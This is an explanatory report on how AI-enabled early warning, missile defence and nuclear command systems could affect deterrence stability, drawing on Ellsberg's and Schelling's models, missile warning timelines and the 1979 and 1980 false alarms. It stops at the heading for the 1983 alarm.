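# Stability of nuclear deterrence under AI-enabled early warning and missile defence

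## How the ability to strike back deters a nuclear attack

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that whoever launches it would suffer unacceptable damage in return. Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

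To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack. A first strike, or disarming strike, aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A state with a thousand warheads parked at three airfields would have very little second-strike capability, since a rival could remove the threat by striking first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ellsberg (1960) warned that deterrence does not follow automatically from both sides having nuclear weapons. He took the point from his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued that a Soviet attack without warning might cripple American forces so badly that the Soviet Union would suffer less in return than it had in earlier wars.

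Counterforce means targeting an opponent's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists bomber bases, submarine bases, missile silos, air defences, command centres and weapon stores as typical counterforce targets. Many of these are hardened, buried, mobile or well defended, so a counterforce attack takes many accurate weapons of several kinds. Striking industry and similar "countervalue" targets takes fewer and less accurate weapons. This difference favours the side that retaliates, because an attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy nearly all of the victim's nuclear forces, while the victim can strike back with the few weapons that survive.

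### Where states keep their weapons

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one missile. Silos are cheap to keep on alert and easy to reach with orders, but they do not move, so a rival with good maps and accurate warheads knows exactly where to aim. Mobile launchers, usually heavy trucks, lack a silo's concrete protection and survive only as long as the rival cannot find them in time to hit them. Missile submarines are the hardest to find when on patrol, but water makes them harder to reach by radio, and in port they are as exposed as any building. Bombers are vulnerable on the runway, slow in the air, and must fly through air defences, but a commander can launch them on a doubtful warning and call them back.

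The United States keeps submarines, bombers and missiles in silos because these weapons fail in different ways. Strategists call this mix the triad. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026, leaving out the short-range weapons of the United States and Russia.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Missiles on land | Missiles at sea | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 13 submarines, up to 208 missiles | 60 bombers |
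| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 submarines, up to 280 missiles | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 775 launchers, about 340 of them silos | 6 submarines, up to 72 missiles | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | none | 4 submarines, up to 64 missiles | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 submarines, up to 64 missiles | none until the early 2030s |
| India | 190 | 88 launchers | perhaps 3 working submarines | 48 |
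| Pakistan | 170 | 126 launchers | none yet | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 launchers | possibly 20 cruise missiles | about 50 |
| North Korea | about 60 | several types, numbers uncertain | none thought operational | none listed |

Stockpile totals are a poor guide to how many warheads are ready to fire. China has about 620 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that only around 34 were on launchers in January 2026. China's launcher count also includes 300 intermediate-range launchers, only a third of which have a nuclear role. Nuclear forces are also becoming harder for outsiders to estimate. New START, the last treaty that required Washington and Moscow to exchange data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026. France has also stopped publishing its figures, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and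 colleagues (2025).

### The retaliation chain

Between a state's stockpile and an enemy's territory lie several steps at which a retaliatory warhead can drop out. It has to survive the attack, its crew has to receive the order, and it has to penetrate the defences. A simple product captures this retaliation chain:

R = N × s × c × q

The number of warheads that reach their targets in a retaliatory strike is R = N × s × c × q, where N is the number the state holds, s is the share that survives the first strike, c is the share of survivors whose crews receive the order to fire, and q is the share of those that gets past enemy defences. For example, if a state has 400 warheads and 30 per cent survive, 120 are left. If the order reaches the crews of 90 per cent of those, the crews launch 108. If 90 per cent of the 108 get past the defences, about 97 arrive.

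American planners use a similar formula. The Department of Defense handbook defines a weapon's probability of arrival as its mechanical reliability, times its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, times its chance of penetrating defences. This definition has no term for receiving the launch order. Leaving it out may be reasonable when planning a strike the president has already ordered, but an attacker would have a strong reason to stop the order getting through. The retaliation chain does not account for mechanical failure, which would reduce the 97 warheads to about 87 if nine in ten missiles worked.

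Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves R, and a zero in any term makes R zero. Losses at different links also compound. Suppose a rival's better sensors cut s from 0.3 to 0.15 and its better interceptors cut q from 0.9 to 0.5. Together these changes reduce the arriving warheads from 97 to 27, though neither looks decisive alone. The victim would need about 1,440 warheads to restore the old figure. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, observed that thinking about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament view that each side should be allowed fewer missiles. Deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive an attack, and a low ceiling may leave too few.

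The formula gives an average, which can mislead. For example, the UK has about 120 warheads available for use, but only about 40 are at sea at any time, all on a single submarine. A surprise attack on the home port would put s at about one third, and with c and q at 0.9, about 32 warheads would arrive. If the attacker also found the submarine on patrol, none would. The survival of those 40 warheads is therefore close to all or nothing, and in many cases command is too. A c of 0.9 could mean that nine crews in ten receive the order, or that there is a one in ten chance that no crew does.

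AI can change s, c and q. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images, or faint submarine noises in sonar records, would lower a rival's s. Software that reroutes messages around damage could raise a state's c, but an attack on that software could lower it. Missile defences that distinguish warheads from decoys more reliably would lower q.

None of these values is public, and a state cannot measure its own, because s depends on what the rival's sensors can see and q on how well the rival's interceptors work. Governments therefore rely on estimates, and cautious governments use pessimistic ones. If the state with 400 warheads fears that its survival rate is 0.1, it believes that it can deliver only 32 warheads, whatever the real number is. It will then look for remedies, such as building more weapons, dispersing them earlier in a crisis, or arranging to fire sooner. *Artificial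 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an essay by a retired US Air Force general, similarly argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its command systems could be destabilising. By the same reasoning, a submarine-hunting programme that does not work can still be destabilising if the other side thinks it works.

### When fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

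Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It comes in degrees, and a later RAND study treated "first-strike stability" as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next hundred years.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how stability can fail between two sides that both want peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could build up into a war. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and shooting first is safer than shooting second.

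Ellsberg turned this predicament into a threshold. A leader has two choices, to wait or to strike. Give peace a value of 0, striking first a value of −80 and suffering a first strike a value of −100. Striking first is terrible, because the victim's surviving weapons hit back, but it is a little less terrible than going second. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. Then:

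- striking yields −80 for certain;
- waiting yields −100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an expected value of −100p.

Striking first is better only when −80 is greater than −100p, that is, when p is above 0.8. In general, the threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk", is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from suffering a first strike. A leader with these payoffs would wait even in a very frightening crisis, and would strike only if highly confident that an attack was coming.

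Now suppose the leader's forces get better at destroying the rival's weapons. Fewer warheads come back, so the value of striking first rises from −80 to −30 and the threshold falls to 0.3. The leader still much prefers peace and wants conquest no more than before. But an intelligence estimate of a 40 per cent chance of attack, which would previously have been a reason to wait, is now a reason to strike first. The rival can also work out that the leader's threshold has dropped, which gives it reason to raise its own estimate of being attacked.

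Ellsberg's example was a proposal to base unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed them, so they would have added almost nothing to retaliation, but they would have added a good deal to an American first strike and so lowered the Soviet threshold for striking first. Submarines, hardened missiles and mobile missiles raise the other side's threshold when they make retaliation more certain without making a first strike much more attractive. In the limiting case, where striking first is as bad as being struck first, the threshold reaches 1 and a leader would wait even if certain that an attack was coming.

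In Schelling's model, fear does not build step by step between rational players who know the basic risks, as the burglar story suggests it would. In one version, each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each player also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With these payoffs, the tipping point is a chance of 0.5. If both players have a 0.2 chance of a mistaken attack, neither chooses to attack, and knowing about each other's worries doesn't change that. If both have a 0.8 chance, both attack at once.

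Schelling found two additional factors that could produce a spiral. One is nervousness, since a frightened person is more likely to shoot. The other is a fallible warning system. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence of one so as to miss fewer real attacks, which raises the odds that a false alarm sets off its own weapons. Its rival then faces more danger and adjusts its own warning system in turn. Each adjustment is sensible, but both sides can end up worse off than if neither had made one. A state can therefore sometimes gain by visibly limiting its own capacity for surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. In Schelling's analogy, two distrustful partners each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

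These models treat a government as one calculating person, though Ellsberg himself listed erratic behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail. The threshold calculation includes only two choices, but real leaders can also disperse forces, negotiate, or use a few weapons and pause. It omits allies, years of arms racing, and smaller wars that states may feel free to fight because the nuclear balance looks safe. It also assumes that the leader can assign numbers to p and to outcomes that nobody has experienced.

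The last assumption matters most for AI. The threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.3 only if the value of striking first rises sharply. If a leader regards 27 arriving warheads as nearly as unbearable as 97, a better first strike might raise that value only from −99 to −95, and the threshold would fall only from 0.99 to 0.95. Much of the dispute over whether new technology endangers deterrence is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and this cannot be determined by arithmetic. Ellsberg said of the framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions".

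### Launch on warning

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can try to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons are left.

Launch on warning raises s. If it lets the state with 400 warheads save 80 per cent of them instead of 30, the number arriving rises from 97 to about 259 without any new missiles. But a false alarm could start the war that the arsenal exists to prevent. There is little time to catch a mistake, because an intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, and detection, assessment and the passing of orders must all happen before then. If the sensors miss an attack or the leader hesitates, s drops back to 0.3.

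States with many missile silos are the most tempted to launch on warning, since silos are the easiest weapons for a rival to target. States that trust their submarines have less need to do so. In 1981, President Reagan signed a directive ordering the American military not to rely on irrevocable launches on warning, but to stay ready to send up bombers, which can turn back. *Air Force Magazine* had already called for weapons that need not be launched as soon as a warning appears, in its introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

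China may be moving toward launch on warning. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Department of Defense has judged since 2022 that China is adopting a similar strategy, called "early warning counterstrike", and reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. No public evidence confirms that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. China still declares that it will never use nuclear weapons first, which is consistent with launch on warning if firing after the other side launches counts as going second.

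### Nuclear command and the kinds of AI that could enter it

The c in the formula depends on NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications: the people and systems that warn, decide and pass on orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as the nervous system of the triad. The US Department of Defense gives it five functions:

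- force management, which covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces;
- planning, which means preparing and revising plans for using them;
- situation monitoring, the collection and assessment of information about friendly and hostile forces, including early warning;
- decision-making, the review and consultation that come before any order to use or move nuclear weapons;
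- force direction, which means carrying out the decision, including orders to stop or to disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.

As this list shows, c depends on more than radio links. An order reaches the crews only if someone with authority is alive, knows what is happening and decides in time. NC3 must also meet two requirements that American officials call "always/never": weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never otherwise. These requirements conflict. For instance, giving more officers launch authority makes retaliation more likely after an attack on the capital, but it also makes it more likely that someone fires without a valid order.

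The American system is old and sprawling. Cortino and Murphy put it at over 250 components, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200. The number depends on what one counts as part of the system, which also makes it hard to say whether the system includes AI.

"AI" covers several kinds of software with different weaknesses. Rule-based automation follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if two independent sensors report a launch, sound the alarm". Engineers can read and test the rules, but the software can fail in situations nobody foresaw. Armed forces have used computers in warning and air defence since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles.

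Developers train a machine-learning classifier on labelled examples, such as satellite images with and without missile trucks. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then gives each new image a score, and a person has to choose the score above which the system reports a truck. Accuracy depends on how closely the new data resemble the training data, which is a problem for missile warning because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

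A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can summarise reports, estimate an opponent's intentions or draft options for a commander. Its output is open-ended prose, so testers cannot check every possible answer, and a small change in the question may change the advice. An AI agent is such a model with software tools and permission to take several steps unaided. Shanahan thought the language models of 2025 were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, and saw "enormous risks" in agents.

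Because of these differences, each kind of software affects the chain at different points. Classifiers mainly help to find hidden weapons and tell warheads from decoys, so they affect s and q. Rule-based automation affects how quickly and reliably an order travels. Language models would be used for decision support, meaning software that sorts information, estimates intent or proposes options to a human who decides.

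It is unclear how much of this is already in use. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda wrote in 2026 that machine learning clearly already contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems, though they assumed that it mostly does supporting work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. These views may differ partly because of how NC3 is defined, since a program that schedules missile repairs counts as part of the system only under some definitions. Shanahan did expect AI to spread through the neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, and worried that leaders might not know when it had shaped the information they received.

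## How missile warning works and where AI enters it

Early warning relies on satellites, radars and crews to detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. A state that plans to launch on warning needs a correct judgement within minutes, while one that plans to ride out an attack can wait.

### From the plume to the president

An intercontinental missile's motors burn for the first four to seven minutes of flight and leave a plume hot enough for an infrared sensor in orbit to detect. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would handle such a missile fired from Russia, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive.

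A satellite detects the missile's plume about one minute after launch and sends the data to warning teams at several command centres. These include NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Four minutes after launch, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. They therefore have about three minutes to assess the data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) gives a similar estimate of three or four minutes. If confidence is medium or high, officers spend up to five minutes contacting the president and whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses.

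At this point the ground radars may not have detected the missile. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line, so the missile first has to climb above the horizon. In Blair's timeline, the radars pick it up ten to fifteen minutes after launch. The teams then confirm the attack, and computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land. The president has until about minute 17 to decide. Silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

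Officers would therefore call the president on satellite evidence alone, and radar confirmation would arrive while the president was deliberating. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, also thinks evidence from the main warning satellites might be enough to wake the president. Estimates of how long the later steps take vary. Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, gives the launch process for silo missiles as two minutes, while Blair allows about five minutes between the president's decision and the first launch, though they may be measuring from different starting points.

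Submarines can fire from much closer. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) estimated that Russian radars would give leaders ten minutes to respond to a missile from the Norwegian Sea, and that American systems would give about twice as long. In a briefing, the physicist Theodore Postol put Russia's radar warning of an American Trident missile at seven to eight minutes (Postol, 2022). Postol (2024) estimates the minimum time each step of a launch in response would take once a missile comes into radar view. The table compares these estimates with Blair's.

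| Step | Land-based missile fired at the US (Blair) | Missile seen by radar only, as in a submarine attack on Russia (Postol) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile comes into a sensor's view | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Crews track and assess it | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Leaders confer and decide | 13 minutes | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Order reaches crews, who authenticate it | 5 minutes | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Crews launch silo missiles | up to 5 minutes | 1 to 3 minutes |
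| Total | up to 27 minutes | 6 to 12 minutes |

Postol's steps take 5 to 11 minutes, not counting the minute in which the missile climbs into view. Leaders with seven or eight minutes of warning could save their silo missiles only if nearly every step went quickly, and Postol also allows time for the departing missiles to get clear.

American satellites would detect a submarine-launched missile about as soon after launch as a land-based one, but it would have less time left to fly. If it landed after 15 minutes, and detection, assessment, calls and briefing took the first ten, as Blair estimates, five minutes would remain for the decision, the order and the launch. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast to escape detection.

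### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

Hays describes an American requirement, known as dual phenomenology, that at least two distinct types of sensor independently confirm a warning. An infrared sensor registers heat, while a radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a missile's plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Radar can pick up space debris, which has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. The Pentagon issued further guidance on the requirement after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

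Suppose each type of sensor falsely reported an attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once every 2,700 years. That rate holds only if the errors have unrelated causes. If one computer processes both feeds, a fault in it can produce two false reports at once. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a training tape and a faulty computer chip, not from sensor malfunctions.

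A second sensor is valuable because a false warning is hard to recognise from inside the system. Everyone follows the same steps as in a real attack, so nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) contrasts this with an unauthorised launch, which would probably look different enough from normal procedure for designers to block it in advance.

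How well radar can check a satellite warning also depends on where the radars point. The oldest American sites, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, cover the short routes over the Arctic, and radars in Massachusetts and California watch for missiles launched from submarines. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Hays warns that this leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the south, and that China's 2021 tests of a weapon that travels part of the way in orbit made an attack by that route more plausible. A satellite would still detect the launch, but less radar coverage would be available to confirm it.

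### Moving the satellites closer to Earth

According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the first US warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, and satellites made launch on warning more practical from the early 1970s. Most of these satellites sit about 22,000 miles up, in orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, so each can watch one region continuously. They are few, expensive and easy to find, which makes them good targets for anti-satellite weapons. They may also fail to track hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre in flight and are dimmer than a ballistic missile's plume.

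The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is therefore building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. The Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to it since 2020 and plans to spend nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. These figures come from *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress.

Losing one cheap satellite among hundreds would do little damage to the network, and sensors closer to Earth may track gliding weapons better. But each satellite can watch a given area for only about ten minutes and needs replacing after about five years. It also moves quickly over the ground, so the background of its images keeps changing, which makes a faint target harder to pick out.

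Software on board the satellites must find possible missiles in the raw infrared images and form a two-dimensional track, which records an object's position, its motion across the image and its brightness. Lasers then carry the track between satellites and down to the ground. Ground software passes it to military users and combines views from several satellites into a three-dimensional track. GAO refers to algorithms rather than AI when it describes these steps.

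GAO found that the Space Development Agency had not yet demonstrated much of this process. The agency had scaled back the main test of its 27 demonstration satellites. The satellites detected launches only when an operator told them to look, recorded for ten minutes at a time, and took days to send the data to the ground. One contractor launched satellites without their on-board processing software and did not install it on the first of them until March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. By July 2025, only two of four contractors had linked their satellites by laser, and both used terminals from the same supplier.

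The agency began launching its first operational batch in September 2025, about a year late and before it had finished ground testing. These satellites are the first in the network that should detect a launch without prompting. Defence officials told GAO that picking targets out of heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the system, though the agency replied that its contractors had shown several times that they could do it. The military commands that would use the data said they had little insight into how the agency set requirements, and some officials outside the agency were learning about its progress from its LinkedIn page.

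GAO did see some promise in the effort. Its evidence ends in late 2025, so it does not cover the newer satellites' performance since then. Even on the agency's own plan, full capability requires a batch of satellites that starts launching in 2029. Until then, nuclear warning will depend mainly on the older high-orbit satellites and the radars.

The new satellites also lack the certification for nuclear command equipment that the current high-orbit satellites have. The Pentagon grants it through a rigorous process meant to show that equipment will work exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays notes that the Pentagon is deploying networks of cheaper satellites faster than it can work out how to certify them, and asks how much weight their less reliable data should get in a nuclear decision.

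### Russian and Chinese warning

Russia has the same two kinds of sensor as the United States but gets less warning time from them. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in 2015 that Russian radars would first detect a missile ten to fifteen minutes after launch, and that Russia had by then lost its warning satellites. Russia has since launched new ones, and Postol listed at least two as active in 2022. He argued that they still view the edge of the Earth's disc, where a missile's plume stands out against dark space, instead of looking straight down. By that analysis, Russian leaders had a quarter to a third of the warning time of American leaders. The estimate is four years old, and Russia may have improved its satellites since.

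Russia may have too little time to benefit much from the rule that two sensors must agree. Shipler (2022), a journalist, quoted Podvig as saying that Russian radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites. Shipler objected that radar had provided a useful check during a false alarm in 1983. Whether radar warning comes in time may depend on the type of missile. The 1983 alarm concerned missiles launched from the United States, which fly long enough to leave some time after they should have appeared on radar. A missile launched from a submarine close to the Russian coast could leave none.

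Podvig argued in 2006 that upgrading Russia's warning system was more likely to raise the chance of an accident than to lower it, whereas Schelling's padlock analogy supports helping Russia with such an upgrade. One reason to take Podvig's argument seriously is that a government with poor sensors has grounds to doubt an alarm, and may be readier to act on one if its sensors improve. The same objection applies to AI that makes warning more accurate, if leaders' trust in the system grows faster than its accuracy.

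Much less is public about Chinese warning systems. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build one, which suggests that China wanted a capability it did not yet have. China's silo-building, described earlier, is stronger evidence of this and fits the Pentagon's judgement that China is moving towards launch on warning.

If Kristensen and Korda are right that few Chinese warheads are on launchers, most of the force could not fire within minutes. China could load more warheads in a crisis, or the estimate could be too low. On present evidence, China is probably building a launch-on-warning capability that it cannot yet use with most of its missiles.

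### What machine learning does now and what is planned

Early American warning radars already used computers to filter cluttered echoes, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognised the infrared signatures of missile plumes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's systems as semi-automated, in that they detect and track possible launches and people interpret the results. The machine-learning tools in the table would add to these systems or replace parts of them.

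| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older automated detection | Radar echoes and infrared images | Possible launches and their tracks | Warning crews | Fielded |
| Sorting real tracks from false ones | An object's speed, shape and altitude | Whether it is likely to be a missile | Warning operators | In development in 2024 |
| Matching infrared signatures | A suspected launch and records of known missiles | How well they match | Warning operators | Proposed |
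| Detecting faulty sensors | The sensors' own readings | An alert about unusual patterns | Warning operators | Proposed |
| Fusing many sources | Radar, satellite, video and intelligence data | Displays and alerts with confidence scores | Operators and other software | Planned; bids were due in September 2026 |

The defence company Northrop Grumman was developing the track-sorting software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. A forest fire is hot but stays in place, and an airliner moves but never climbs like a rocket. A classifier trained on many such objects can combine these clues to score a new one, so that crews spend their three minutes on the tracks most likely to be missiles.

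It is unclear whether the Space Force adopted the track-sorting software. In November 2026 Agahi was still saying that its benefits would follow "if successful". Northrop has moved further into AI for missile defence, announcing a partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The partnership does not show that the software entered service.

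Signature matching has better training data than most uses of AI in nuclear warning because satellites have recorded decades of test launches, and each launch shows what a particular type of missile looks like. The method should work worst on new or modified missiles. It also identifies only the object, and as Agahi points out, deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

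Fault detection software checks sensor readings for signs of broken equipment. This could be useful, since technical failures have caused several false alarms. However, an attacker might begin by jamming or damaging sensors, and software that classified the resulting readings as faults could hide the first sign of the attack.

The most ambitious plan is for data fusion. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, seeks software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software should separate objects that are close together, attribute events to particular actors and update its picture continuously. It must display new data within five seconds, and preferably within two. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial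 Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the same office had asked in February 2026 for cheap commercial sensors to track missiles and tell them from decoys, with a demonstration in orbit within two years. These sensors would give such software more data to combine.

Cutting the crews' first assessment from three minutes to five seconds would leave most of the warning timeline unchanged. Software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, and it can do little to get a president on the phone faster. In Blair's sequence, instant assessment would save at most three minutes, extending the president's deliberation from roughly seven minutes to about ten at most. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer discussion among more people. The gain would be proportionally larger in Russia, where Postol estimates that leaders would have only one to three minutes to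 confer, but the pressure to accept the software's answer unchecked would also be greater.

Fusion could also weaken the rule that two sensors must agree. If crews see a single alert with a score of 95 per cent, they may not know whether satellite and radar each detected the missile or whether the software inferred one report from the other. The Defense Innovation Unit requires the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would help if crews have time to look. Showing the separate satellite and radar reports beside the fused result would be safer.

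The planned software would alert people and also feed automated command systems directly. The project description covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. If the Pentagon did connect the software to nuclear warning, which informs a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, fully automated use would be hard to reconcile with American policy. Since 2022 the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision.

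Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the policy, nevertheless argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout the nuclear command system and will greatly benefit early warning, so long as the president alone decides to launch. That division of roles is easiest to defend when leaders have time to question the warning. Under launch on warning, as Podvig observed, they would have to rely on the warning system's information.

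## False alarms, missed attacks and whether AI reduces them

American and Soviet warning systems have both reported missile attacks that never happened. Declassified papers and later interviews show fairly clearly what caused three of these false alarms, in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and how the crews on duty found out they were false.

### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles were part of a simulated attack for testing new software at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated data reached the live system and stayed there for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

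NORAD took eight minutes from the first false reading to conclude that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the delay at six minutes and says that satellite data showing no missiles exposed the error. The simulation imitated a full-scale Soviet strike and appeared on screens at several command posts at once. According to a declassified report in the National Security Archive's collection, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was spurious.

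Nobody established how the data got onto the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this explanation a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

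Similar mistakes continued. On 6 March 1980, a satellite station in Australia sent test data as real because a switch was set wrongly, though the test team noticed, according to a memo held by the National Security Archive. NORAD eventually got a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again.

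### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The chip was in the equipment that sent the messages, so the fault arose after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data, and NORAD had no way to see what it was transmitting.

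Podvig reconstructed the events of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2.25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the display cleared, but six minutes after the first reading it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Then a display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and, soon after, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

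Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, 24 minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off as part of the standard response. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 33 minutes.

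The alarm may have come within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to ring Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour when that day's alarm began.

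On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Investigators blamed the chip, but Podvig points out that stray 2s cannot explain a display of six missiles that day, or a display of 9,000 during a brief glitch on 28 May.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and starting a bomber's engines is reversible. GAO (1985) later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig was struck by how long the alarm lasted. The operators had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig suspects that they would have found an assessment from a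 sophisticated AI system even harder to dismiss, and that calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached that assessment.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

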